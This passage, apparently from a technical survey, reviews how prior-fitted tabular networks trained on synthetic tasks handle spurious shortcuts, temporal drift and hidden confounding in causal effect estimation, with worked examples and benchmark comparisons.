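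The networks always scored between 99.5 and 100 per cent on new images of the training categories, so accuracy on those images would not have revealed any of these differences. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore had to choose their training settings by accuracy on the held-out categories.

On Waterbirds-severe, the best network had a worst-group accuracy of 2.3 per cent, while ordinary training on the same 256 images reached 65.4 per cent. The network, which had been trained on millions of tasks with planted shortcuts, therefore depended far more on this shortcut than a classifier without that training.

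The researchers varied the length of the added background vector and found that the network began to fail when the vector was about 40 per cent as long as the average embedding. The vector's effect on squared distance grows with the square of its length. If the average embedding has length 1, two embeddings of that length at right angles have a squared distance of 2. Adding a background vector of length 1 to one embedding and subtracting it from the other typically increases their squared distance by 4, so images on opposite backgrounds are far apart whatever birds they show. With a vector of length 0.4, the increase is only 0.64.

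### Resisting one type of shortcut or shortcuts in general

Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the network specialised in grafted features and could not handle a strong vector that affects every column. This combines two explanations, that the shortcut was of a new type and that it was stronger than any in training. The 40 per cent threshold suggests that strength was the problem, since the network handled the same type of vector when it was short. But they plotted that curve only for the network with group labels and repeated examples. Running the same test on a network trained with ordinary queries would show how much of the tolerance came from the planted shortcuts.

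Shuffling the columns made it possible to learn from the support rows, but it also made the failure on Waterbirds-severe worse. Networks trained on iNaturalist with the columns in their original order scored between 57 and 64 per cent there. The researchers leave the reason open. One possibility is that these networks had stored which DINOv2 columns describe animals and could use that information when the support rows were misleading, while a network trained on shuffled columns had only the support rows to use.

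The grafting program also made the task easier than it can be in practice. In its support examples, the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time, while the untouched columns always belong to the right category. A network could therefore do well by relying on whichever features fit the labels better, without learning anything else about shortcuts. In one of Lin and colleagues' two constructed cases, the stable feature fitted the labels less well than the misleading one, so a network that did this would rely on the wrong feature.

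Later theoretical work supports both the success and its limits. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies small worst-case changes to the query rather than failed shortcuts. It proves that a deep enough linear transformer trained on such changes can approach the lowest possible error under them, even on new tasks from the same family, whereas one trained in the standard way cannot, even with unlimited tasks and support examples. In this setting, more varied tasks therefore cannot replace training on changed queries, although the proof assumes the same type of change in training and testing.

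Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove robustness for all test distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution, measured by chi-squared divergence. This divergence is infinite if the test tasks include any that the training distribution rules out, so this kind of guarantee covers shortcuts that the generator produces too rarely, but not a type that it never produces. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes existing PFNs for being tied to the tasks in their training prior, and proposes a way to let them adapt to a new prior at test time.

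Planting more varied shortcuts might make the training generalize more widely. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that as training tasks become more diverse, transformers trained on linear functions switch from a solution that works only on tasks similar to the training tasks to one that works on all linear functions. The grafting program varied the categories and columns but always used the same operation and the same 10 per cent share of exceptions. Harutyunyan and colleagues recommend varying the shortcuts' strength, their number and how they are created. No one appears to have published that experiment or a direct replication of Harutyunyan and colleagues' own.

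Artificial shifts can also be used to train a model that selects a method instead of making the predictions itself. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) trained such a selector on datasets with many types of shift. The selector ranks the available training algorithms using only summary characteristics of a new dataset, and it identified good ones for shifts it had not seen. The choice of method would matter a great deal on Waterbirds-severe, where GroupDRO reached 78.6 per cent and the best in-context network reached 2.3 per cent.

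### Who identifies the shortcut

Constructing balanced queries requires knowing the shortcut's value for every training example, which for real images means labelling backgrounds by hand. Conventional methods have the same requirement. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several ways of correcting a classifier that uses a shortcut, and all but one of them need group labels. Some methods try to avoid using these labels. For example, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) gives more weight to examples on which the model is uncertain. Such methods still depend on an assumption about how shortcuts differ from other features, and the colored-digit experiments described earlier show what happens when such an assumption is wrong.

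Where group labels exist, some remedies are also simpler than a new training program. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a network on sequences with 32 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, which removed the shortcut from the support images. With shuffled columns it reached 90.4 per cent, compared with 90.0 for the balanced-query network with the same number of biased support images. *HSFM* (2026) likewise leaves the image network unchanged and adjusts only the final classifier. It fits the classifier on a support set and evaluates it on a separate set of difficult examples, which resembles the split between biased support images and balanced queries.

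In a table, a bank that knows the branch column is a shortcut can simply delete it, although other columns may still reveal the branch. Planted shortcuts would be most valuable when nobody knows which column is misleading. The artificial tasks supply the annotations during training, and a network trained without group labels as input needs none afterwards. But this is also the case in which the iNaturalist networks benefited least from balanced queries.

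The closest parallel for tables is *FairPFN* (2025), a PFN trained on tables generated from structural causal models to identify and remove the causal effect of a protected attribute, such as sex, on the label. A law or the user specifies the attribute, so the network doesn't have to learn which column's effect to remove. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu and Khalil, 2026) reports that TabPFN, which lacks this training, is somewhat robust to spurious correlations but improves fairness only moderately and inconsistently.

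### Support rows from several environments

Harutyunyan and colleagues took all their support examples from a single environment. A predictor may benefit from unlabelled examples from the place where it will be used, as well as from comparing labelled rows from several hospitals. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues argued in *Context is Environment* (2024) that in-context learners should use such unlabelled examples to adapt to the new environment. TabPFN cannot use its query rows this way, because it processes each of them separately.

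Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, changed TabPFN's support rows without changing its weights. In their simulated hospital data, three columns contain the patient's true state, three contain an artefact of the measuring equipment and four contain noise. A hidden confounder affects both the artefact and the outcome. To measure reliance on the artefact, they replaced a query row's artefact columns with values from another hospital and recorded how much the prediction changed. They did the same with the true-state columns and divided the first change by the second. A ratio above 1 means the artefact affects the prediction more than the true state does.

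In a setting with a strong artefact the ratio was 5.8. More support rows made it worse. In a similar test, going from 16 rows to 512 raised the ratio from 3.1 to 5.0, because the network became surer of a correlation that was really there. For their linear model, Vlontzos and colleagues proved that neither more rows nor stronger regularisation removes the reliance. They tried two remedies:

| Support rows | Reliance on the artefact (ratio) | Prediction error in new hospitals |
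|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 | 3.49 |
| Equal numbers from each hospital | 2.2 | 3.18 |
| Each row also copied with another hospital's artefact values | 0.07 | 3.54 |

The copying method almost eliminated reliance on the artefact, but the error in new hospitals rose slightly. Using equal numbers of rows from each hospital reduced the error by 9 per cent. The baseline for this reduction is unclear, because the paper describes the standard rows in one place as coming from a single hospital and in another as a random sample from all of them, which would already be close to balanced.

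The paper's equations suggest why removing the predictor's reliance on the artefact did not help. A new hospital changes the artefact's average level, but the hidden confounder still links the artefact to the outcome in the same way. The artefact columns therefore remain useful once the predictor adjusts for the new level, and a predictor that ignores them loses that information.

The researchers built a confounded outcome into real measurements of pancreas cells. On this data, the copying method reduced the ratio from 3.4 to 0.4 but increased the error from 1.7 to 9.1. They attribute the increased error to the copied rows, which combine values that no real laboratory would produce. The method also requires the user to know or estimate which columns contain the artefact.

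Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, analyse hidden confounding theoretically. In their analysis, prediction bias grows in proportion to the strength of the confounding, and adding a few unconfounded examples to the support rows in the context corrects this bias. A hospital could obtain such examples from a small randomised trial, but they are rarely available for data that an organisation collected in its ordinary work.

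## Training on causal models that drift over time

In most of the experiments so far, the support rows came from a single environment, so they could not show which relations between columns were likely to change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which Helli and colleagues built in 2024, takes support rows from a series of periods, along with the period of each row. If a column's relation to the label has already changed between periods, the network can give that column less weight or extrapolate the change. On real tables, this approach raised accuracy on later periods by two to three percentage points but barely improved the ranking of rows. The model has done no better than ordinary TabPFN on shifts unrelated to time.

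### How the generator works

The generator produces each artificial table in six steps:

1. Draw a base SCM at random, as for ordinary TabPFN. Every arrow in its graph stands for a small random neural network, so one causal relation involves several numerical weights.
2. Choose a few arrows that will change over time and keep the others fixed.
3. Draw a second SCM. Its input is the time, and its outputs determine how far each weight on the chosen arrows moves.
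4. Draw a series of periods with varying numbers of rows, sometimes with gaps between them.
5. For each period, run the second SCM once, update the weights and generate that period's rows with fresh noise.
6. Cut the table at one point in time. The earlier rows become support rows and the later ones query rows.

The second SCM produces correlated changes in the weights, as when a new policy alters several relations at once, whereas a simpler generator could move each weight independently at random. The second SCM's outputs are functions of time that continue into the later periods, so the support rows contain some information about those periods. Changing only a few arrows also helps, because the early rows would contain little information about the later ones if everything changed. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that relations in real data often do not change in this way and call the construction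 a heuristic.

The network receives each row's period number c through an encoding called Time2Vec, which turns it into a short list of numbers. The first is ωc + φ and the rest are sin(ωc + φ), with ω and φ learned separately for each entry. The sine entries are meant to help with cycles. Using the plain period number instead lowered accuracy on later periods only from 0.744 to 0.742, so the encoding explains little of the model's performance.

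In Bayesian terms, a process φ now consists of both SCMs, and the prediction also depends on the query row's period c:

$$p(y \mid x, c, D) = \int p_c(y \mid x, \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D, x, c)\; d\varphi$$

The support rows D determine which histories of change are plausible. Each plausible history implies a rule for period c, and the prediction averages over those rules.

Later generators that change over time include TabPFN-3's "temporal prior" and the one in *CaDrift* (2026), which produces drifting data streams.

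### One changing arrow, three kinds of shift

The generator does not need a separate mechanism for each kind of shift. Suppose the SCM is a chain, A → B → C, and only the arrow from A to B changes. The kind of shift depends on which nodes end up as features, label or unrecorded variables:

| Features | Label | Unrecorded | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | – | How common each combination of A and B is | Covariate shift |
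| C | B | A | How common each label is | Prior-probability shift |
| A | B | C | How the label depends on A | Concept shift |
| A | C | B | How the label depends on A | Concept shift |

In the second row, A could be the number of stolen card numbers in circulation, B whether a payment is fraudulent, and C the amount paid. If stolen numbers start to cause more fraud, fraudulent payments become more common, but their amounts follow the same distribution as before.

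The first and last rows have the same label and differ only in whether the table includes B. Leaving out a variable turns a covariate shift into a concept shift, as with the bank's unrecorded campaign. Because the generator places the features, the label and the changing arrows at random, its tables contain all three kinds of shift and mixtures of them.

### An example with one drifting weight

Suppose a table has one feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label equals w times x plus noise with variance 1. The weight w was 1 in the first period, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third, and each period has the same number of rows. If w keeps falling at the same rate, it will be −0.2 in the fourth period, which reverses the feature's relation to the label. But w could also level off at 0.2.

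The table gives the mean squared error in the fourth period for four ways of choosing the weight. The lowest possible error is 1.00.

| Method | Weight used | Error if w keeps falling | Error if w levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit all periods together | 0.6 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| Fit the last period only | 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Continue the trend | −0.2 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Average the two possible weights | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

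The last method is the Bayesian answer if the generator produces both continuations equally often. If trends always continued in the generator, the network would learn to follow the third row, which is worse than using the last period alone if the weight levels off. The support rows don't determine which continuation is right, so the prediction again depends on how the generator assumes change works.

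The uncertainty grows with time. By the sixth period, the two possible weights are −1.0 and 0.2, and predicting with their average gives an error of 1.36 whichever one is correct. A good predictor should therefore become less confident the further ahead it predicts.

Helli and colleagues observed this behavior on a simulated dataset in which three clusters of points, one per class, move around and nearly collide. They gave the models data from the first four periods and asked for predictions in the next three. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's decision boundaries moved with the clusters, and its predictions became less certain in later periods. Ordinary TabPFN also received the period as a column, but its boundaries mostly stayed where they had been. Its training includes hardly any examples of predicting beyond the last period in the data it is given.

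In another test on the same dataset, the models predicted the tenth period from a growing number of earlier ones. The drift model needed only four periods to predict well, while ordinary TabPFN needed data from much closer to the tenth.

### Design of the main test

The main evaluation used 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets, and another 12 served for tuning. For each test dataset, Helli and colleagues drew three random cut-off points, with between 30 and 80 per cent of the periods falling before each cut-off. They gave the models the rows from those earlier periods, except for 10 per cent of each period's rows, which they held back as an in-distribution test. The rows after the cut-off formed the out-of-distribution test, which measures performance under shift directly.

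Drift-Resilient TabPFN and ordinary TabPFN were each trained three times, on 30.7 million artificial tables per run. The other baselines included the tree ensembles XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM, each tuned for 20 minutes per split. Most baselines were run in three versions: on all earlier rows with their periods given, on the same rows without the periods, and on only the last period's rows.

The next table compares the drift model with the strongest baseline on the later periods. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives a group of borrowers an 80 per cent chance of default and 70 per cent of them default, the error for that group is 0.10.

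| Measure | Synthetic data, strongest baseline | Synthetic data, drift model | Real data, strongest baseline | Real data, drift model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| F1 | 0.588 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 0.682 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Helli and colleagues picked the strongest baseline separately for each measure, so a column can combine results from several models. On real data, for example, the best baseline F1 comes from ordinary TabPFN without the period as an input, but the best calibration error comes from the version with it.

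### Comparison with ordinary TabPFN given the same information

*StreamTab* (2026), a paper on predicting links in changing networks, distinguishes two ways to make models like TabPFN account for time: adding time to the input columns and building it into the training generator. Drift-Resilient TabPFN does both, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary TabPFN that also receives the period of every row. The following averages cover all 18 datasets.

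| Measure | Ordinary TabPFN with period, later periods | Drift model, later periods | Ordinary TabPFN with period, same periods | Drift model, same periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.885 | 0.879 |
| F1 | 0.620 | 0.689 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.786 | 0.832 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Calibration error | 0.119 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.074 |

The gap between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on later periods fell from 19.7 to 13.5 points. Only 0.6 points of this drop came from lower in-distribution accuracy, and the rest came from higher accuracy on later periods.

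Ordinary TabPFN had an accuracy of 0.645 on later periods when the period was not included as a column. Including it raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and changing the generator raised it by another 5.6. Using only the most recent period would have given an accuracy of 0.670, lower than using all periods with their labels.

On the real datasets, by contrast, ordinary TabPFN scored 0.704 without the period, and the published averages imply that it scored between 0.705 and 0.712 with it. Adding the period therefore raised the score by less than one point, while training on the drifting generator added between 2.4 and 3.1 points. In ROC-AUC, the model trained on the drifting generator beat ordinary TabPFN with the period by at most 0.008.

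On real data, the drift model's in-distribution accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.814 compared with 0.822. This is probably because the generator splits each artificial table at one point in time, so the network mostly practises predicting later rows. A perfectly trained network could avoid at least part of this loss, since the period shows that an in-distribution row comes from the past.

The drift model has one advantage unrelated to the idea being tested, because its generator was tuned for shifted data. Helli and colleagues tried about 40 settings of the generator, using the tuning datasets, which also contain shifts. Ordinary TabPFN's generator had no comparable tuning, though both models then went through the same search over 300 ways of preprocessing the data.

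Methods designed for robustness did much worse than the drift model on these small tables. A version of GroupDRO that treats stretches of time as groups reached an accuracy of 0.58 over all datasets, while a plain neural network given the period as an input reached 0.63. Helli and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rows, from which these methods must learn everything, whereas the drift model has already learned from artificial tables how to respond to change.

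### Why the gains on real data are smaller

The drift model's lead over the strongest baseline shrinks from 8.9 points of accuracy on synthetic data to 2.4 on real data, and from 9.5 points of ROC-AUC to 0.2. The 0.2-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. Helli and colleagues say the lead shrinks because their synthetic datasets have stronger shifts on average, which leaves more room for improvement, and because real shifts are more complicated and harder to extrapolate.

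The synthetic datasets also suit the generator unusually well. In one, two crescent-shaped classes turn by 18 degrees in every period. In others, a small circle slides around inside a larger one, or the share of one class falls steadily from 95 to 5 per cent. The drift generator produced none of these datasets, but all of them change in a regular way that continues after the cut-off. On the rotating crescents, the drift model predicted the last of ten periods with 98.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.8 and 96.5 per cent for two specialised methods, DRAIN and GI. These tests show that the network can continue a regular movement, but the smaller gains on real data suggest that real data move this way less often.

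On real data, accuracy and calibration improved, but ROC-AUC, which measures how well the network ranks rows, hardly did. So the network probably adjusted its probabilities to the new period more than it learned which columns to distrust. For example, if defaults become twice as common, a bank's model may still rank borrowers correctly but predict too few defaults. Correcting those probabilities is useful, but it is little evidence that the network relies less on shortcuts.

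Some of the real datasets use a substitute for calendar time. The heart disease data is divided into four-year bands of patient age, so the models learn from younger patients and predict for older ones. The house price data from Ames, Iowa, is divided by year of construction. The other eight test datasets use dates or sequences of events, including electricity prices by week, US census records by year and the games of a chess player.

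One of these eight has a different problem. Its task is to predict deaths among residents of a Minnesota county, but its features include the number of days from enrolment to death or last follow-up, which nobody would know when making a prediction. This feature also creates its own shift, because the study had less time to follow people who joined later. The same follow-up time therefore means something different for early and late participants, and a model that knows the enrolment year can correct for this.

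Ten datasets is a small sample for estimating an average gain, and the published confidence intervals reflect only the variation between training runs, not how much the result would change with ten other datasets. In a rank test across all 18 datasets, the drift model was significantly better than the tree ensembles, but it was significantly better than every leading baseline only in F1. Newer benchmarks with temporal tasks, such as the one in *Beyond IID* (2026), would allow a larger test.

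In real tables, the recorded period is often only a rough guide to when the process changed. Helli and colleagues therefore tried training the network with imperfect period labels, moving the boundaries between periods, merging neighboring periods and adding noise. This made predictions on the tuning datasets worse overall. Exact labels seem to help the network learn how processes change, even if the labels it later receives are approximate.

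### A re-test on shifts that are mostly not temporal

Nguyen and colleagues later tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets while developing a detector for harmful shifts, to see whether a drift-trained model would make such a detector unnecessary. They subtracted ordinary TabPFN's OOD accuracy from the drift model's, so a negative number means the drift model did worse.

The average was −1.4 points, and −2.2 points where the shift had substantially harmed ordinary TabPFN. These averages count one dataset twice because Nguyen and colleagues encoded its images in two ways. Every shift that harmed ordinary TabPFN also harmed the drift model. The table shows some of the results.

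| Dataset | Support rows | Query rows | Ordinary TabPFN | Drift model | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Calls in May–August 2008 | Calls in October–November 2008 | 85.9% | 85.9% | +0.1 |
| Heart disease | Patients in Cleveland | Patients in Hungary | 66.8% | 65.6% | −1.2 |
| Forest cover | 2,000–2,500 metres | Above 3,000 metres | 6.9% | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background matches bird | Background contradicts bird | 87.1% | 82.3% | −4.8 |
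| CIFAR-10 | Original test images | Newly collected images | 67.0% | 59.2% | −7.8 |
| PACS | Photographs | Paintings, cartoons, sketches | 72.0% | 64.0% | −8.0 |

Only the bank marketing data are split by time. The split separates calls made before the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 from calls made after it, when interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. The drift model gained nothing on these data, as one would expect if the earlier calls contained no sign of the coming change.

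The model was not designed for the other shifts. Their support rows come from one hospital region, one sex or one style of picture, so they contain no earlier changes for the network to learn from. The paper also doesn't specify what the drift model received as the period of each row. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the losses to the generator's assumption of gradual drift, which is wrong for these datasets. They add that a model trained for one family of shifts will generally do worse on others.

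Another explanation is that Drift-Resilient TabPFN is based on an older model. It builds on the first version of TabPFN, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used version 2.5 for ordinary TabPFN. The two models therefore differ in architecture and in the rest of the generator, as well as in drift.

The pattern of losses partly supports this explanation. On the seven datasets that began as tables, the drift model was 0.3 points better on average. All of the average loss came from images and texts that a separate network had turned into rows of 512 to 1,024 numbers, and the first TabPFN was known to have difficulty with tables with many columns. On CIFAR-10, the drift model was also 5.4 points worse without any shift. But on PACS and Waterbirds the two models were almost equally accurate in distribution, so general weakness cannot fully explain the drift model's losses there.

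The largest gain, on forest cover, has little practical value because above 3,000 metres both models did worse than random guessing. With seven types of forest, random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

The Waterbirds result is the most relevant to shortcuts. In this version of the data, the background always matches the bird in the support rows and never matches it in the query rows. The network still used the background, despite having been trained on drifting SCMs. Because the support rows contained no exceptions, they gave no evidence that the background was unreliable. The result therefore does not show whether the network would discount a background whose relation to the label had changed from period to period.

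### Nineteen years of kidney patients

Testing that possibility requires real data from many periods. The longest such test of Drift-Resilient TabPFN is *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, a student project by Campos, Rocha and colleagues at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. It used a national registry with 9.6 million records from 67,267 kidney patients between 1997 and 2015. Each row summarised one patient's year, and the models predicted whether the patient died that year.

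For each test year from 2007 to 2015, the in-context predictors received up to 3,000 rows per class from the preceding ten years. The tree ensembles trained on all available rows, after the classes were balanced. The next table shows averages over the nine years. F1 is reported only for the class of patients who died. PR-AUC measures how well a model finds those patients without raising false alarms. Random guessing would give a PR-AUC roughly equal to the death rate, which ranged from 4 to 26 per cent.

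| Model | F1 | PR-AUC | Calibration error | F1 in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.240 | 0.212 |
| Ordinary TabPFN | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| TabICL | 0.222 | 0.165 | 0.263 | 0.109 |
| LightGBM | 0.247 | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.178 |
| XGBoost | 0.238 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.164 |
| Random forest | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.109 |

The drift model was clearly the best at finding the patients who died, and its ranking also improved, unlike in the tests by Helli and colleagues. Its calibration was worse than that of ordinary TabPFN. The study's design probably caused much of the calibration error, because the support rows had equal numbers of deaths and survivals while the test data had the natural death rate. A model that applies the support rows' death rate to the test patients will predict far too many deaths.

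Only the drift model received the year of each row, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its generator from the effect of the year input. When Campos and colleagues drew the support rows from all earlier years instead of the last ten, ordinary TabPFN's F1 rose to 0.263 and its PR-AUC to 0.202, closing about half of the drift model's lead.

The registry's medication records contain a plausible shortcut. The drugs a clinic records depend on billing rules as well as the patient's health, and those rules changed over the years. In 2015, the records also ended early, and recorded deaths fell from about 10 to 4.2 per cent. To measure reliance on the medication records, Campos and colleagues set 11 medication columns to zero for a growing share of the 2015 patients.

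All five ordinary models improved as the medication records were removed. With the records gone for every patient, TabPFN's F1 had risen from 0.141 to 0.201 and XGBoost's from 0.149 to 0.181. These models had evidently learned relations that no longer held. The drift model's F1 fell slightly, from 0.279 to 0.269, with the records removed for half of the patients. A separate analysis of which columns most influenced the predictions supported this explanation. TabICL relied heavily on records of iron supplements and the drug sevelamer, while the drift model relied mainly on dialysis sessions, which are a more direct sign of severe kidney disease.

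This is the most direct evidence that training on drifting SCMs can reduce reliance on a real shortcut, but it is weak. Campos and colleagues ran the drift model's test separately and only up to the halfway point, and a change of 0.01 in a single run could be due to chance. The paper also gives two F1 scores for the drift model on the unaltered 2015 data, 0.212 and 0.279, without explaining the difference. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) uses another drift-aware method to predict suicide risk from the records of two US hospital systems, but that method does not learn from synthetic tasks.

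Repeating the medication test with ordinary TabPFN, with the year added as a column, would show whether the generator made the difference. If removing the medication records then no longer helped TabPFN either, knowing the year would be enough to avoid the shortcut.

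## Training on simulated hidden confounding to predict the effects of interventions

The predictors discussed so far learn to predict labels that arise without intervention, so a network lowers its loss by using confounded columns, as with O'Prior's confounder term. Since 2025, several groups have changed the target. Their generators also simulate what would happen if someone intervened to set one column, the treatment, and the loss compares the network's predictions with those simulated outcomes. A network that treats the confounded association as the treatment's effect then has a higher loss.

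### One table, two targets

Suppose 1,000 patients have an infection, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases. The hospital's table records who got the drug and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was.

| Severity (unrecorded) | Treated patients | Recovered, treated | Untreated patients | Recovered, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 40% | 100 | 30% |
| Mild | 100 | 90% | 400 | 80% |
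| All | 500 | 50% | 500 | 70% |

Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both severe and milder cases. Severe illness lowers that chance by 50 points, and 80 per cent of treated patients are severe cases, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients. This difference in severity adds a bias of −50 × 0.6 = −30 points to the true effect of 10, so treated patients recover 20 points less often than untreated ones.

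If everyone took the drug, 65 per cent would recover, and if nobody did, 55 per cent would. The next table gives the average logarithmic loss of two sets of predictions. The last column shows the loss when a coin toss decides who gets the drug.

| Predicted recovery | Loss on ordinary patients | Loss when treatment is set from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% if treated, 70% if untreated | 0.65 | 0.72 |
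| 65% if treated, 55% if untreated | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A network scored on ordinary patients should therefore predict recovery rates of 50 per cent with treatment and 70 per cent without, and one scored on simulated interventions should predict 65 and 55 per cent. The interventional predictions would still hold if the hospital started treating everyone. In that case 65 per cent of treated patients would recover, not the 50 per cent in last year's records. But the ordinary predictions are better as long as the doctors keep choosing patients in the same way.

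The new loss only specifies what the network should predict. The support rows don't include severity, so whether the network can make the right predictions depends on what else the table contains and on the assumptions built into its generator.

### Do-PFN: one generator for many causal graphs

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, used the broadest generator. It produces each training table as follows:

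1. Draw a random causal graph of up to ten variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through one of three simple functions, plus noise.
2. Choose a yes-or-no treatment and an outcome, and possibly leave some of the other variables out of the table.
3. Generate between 10 and 2,200 support rows in which the treatment follows from its own causes, as it does when doctors choose.
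4. For each query row, draw new noise and record the features as they were before treatment. Then set the treatment from outside and compute the outcome with the same noise, so that it belongs to the same simulated patient.

The network gets the support rows, the query patient's features and the treatment value, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the simulated outcome. In the Bayesian formula, the prediction becomes

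$$p(y \mid do(t), x, D) = \int p(y \mid do(t), x, \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D, x)\; d\varphi$$

where do(t) means that someone sets the treatment to t. The support rows still determine which processes φ are plausible, but each process now contributes its prediction for the intervention.

To isolate the effect of the training target, Robertson and colleagues trained a second network, Dont-PFN, on the same generator but with ordinary outcomes as labels. On six types of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets each, Do-PFN predicted the outcomes of interventions significantly better than Dont-PFN, TabPFN and a random forest. The advantage disappeared on a seventh type of graph, where the treatment is independent of the features and setting it changes nothing else. This is what one would expect if the training target caused the advantage.

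Only part of that advantage concerns confounding. In one of the six graphs, the treatment is assigned at random and changes a recorded feature, which then affects the outcome. The support rows contain this feature's value after treatment and the query rows contain its value before, so an ordinary predictor wrongly uses the earlier value as if it were measured after treatment, even without a confounder.

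The comparison also favors Do-PFN because the test datasets use the same three functions as the training tables and draw weights in the same way. On one graph, a hidden confounder makes the effect impossible to determine exactly, but Do-PFN still had the lowest error and its uncertainty was well calibrated. Robertson and colleagues suggest that such data can contain traces of the causal structure that narrow down the possible effects. But a good Bayesian approximation should be calibrated on average over tables from its own generator, so Do-PFN's calibration here is weak evidence of how it would perform on data from a hospital where confounding is stronger or more common than in training.

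### CausalPFN and CausalFM: an assumption for each generator

*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) excluded hidden confounding from its simulated training data. The simulated processes all satisfy ignorability, which means that patients with the same recorded features are equally likely to get the treatment whatever their outcomes would be with or without it. In the infection example, this would hold if the table had a severity column, and comparing patients of the same severity would then give the correct effect of 10 points. A network trained this way learns to adjust for recorded confounders, but its training includes no unrecorded ones. CausalPFN is attractive mainly because it is convenient to use. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) measured about 0.03 seconds for one pass of CausalPFN over a dataset of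 747 people.

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalFM, which has a separate generator for each of three situations. The user has to decide which situation applies.

- **Back-door adjustment:** the table records every common cause of treatment and outcome, as CausalPFN assumes.
- **Front-door adjustment:** a hidden confounder exists, but the whole effect passes through a recorded intermediate variable that the confounder does not influence directly. Suppose the drug works only by clearing the bacteria. If it raises the share of patients who clear them by 50 points, and clearing them raises recovery by 20 points among patients with the same treatment, the effect is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.
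- **Instrumental variable:** a hidden confounder exists, but the table records something that changes who gets treated, is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a randomly mailed reminder raises the share of treated patients from 40 to 60 per cent and recovery from 59 to 61 per cent. Dividing 2 by 20 gives an effect of 10 points per 100 treated.

For the last two situations, the generator draws a hidden variable that affects both treatment and outcome but does not directly affect the intermediate variable or the instrument. The training label is the difference between a simulated patient's outcomes with and without treatment, which no real dataset contains.

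The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted effects in simulated data. Conventional methods were fitted to each dataset separately.

| Situation | CausalFM | Best conventional method | Do-PFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door | 0.515 | 0.563 | 0.586 |
| Front-door | 0.847 | 0.889 | 1.274 |
| Instrument with two values | 0.422 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Continuous instrument | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.675 |

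CausalPFN scored 0.557 in the back-door test. CausalFM's leads over the conventional methods are small compared with the variation in its own scores between datasets, which had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.34. Its lead over Do-PFN in the front-door test is larger, and Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for it.

### Effects that no generator can recover

Without a severity column, an instrument or an intermediate variable, the infection table could have come from the process described above or from one in which doctors choose patients at random and the drug lowers recovery from 70 to 50 per cent. Both processes give the same frequencies for every combination of treatment and recovery. If half of the generator's tables with these support rows come from each process, the best prediction of the effect is the average of 10 and −20, which is −5 points, and adding a million patients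 would not change it.

Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the generator sometimes draws processes that match the observed data but break the assumption needed to determine the effect, the network's estimate is not guaranteed to approach the true effect as the table grows, unless the resulting errors cancel on average. They criticize Do-PFN on these grounds, because its generator mixes effects that can be determined from the observed data with effects that can't.

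Restricting the generator to tables without hidden confounding can produce a wrong prediction with little uncertainty. For the infection table, a network trained this way would predict an effect of −20 points, when the true effect is 10, and would become more certain with every new patient. A network trained with the broad generator would predict −5 with wide uncertainty. Which generator to use depends on whether the analyst has good reason to believe that the table records every common cause, and training on more varied tables cannot provide that reason.

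Some developers train the network to estimate whether the data can determine an effect at all. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) describes a network for industrial sensor data that was trained partly on confounded cases in which the true effect is zero. For each pair of variables, it outputs the probability that the effect is zero and the probability that the data can determine it. It detected zero effects with an F1 of 0.94, but Talupula and Sharma call these outputs heuristics without formal guarantees. For the infection table, such a probability could reflect only how often the generator uses each of the two processes.

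### Bounds for a stated strength of confounding

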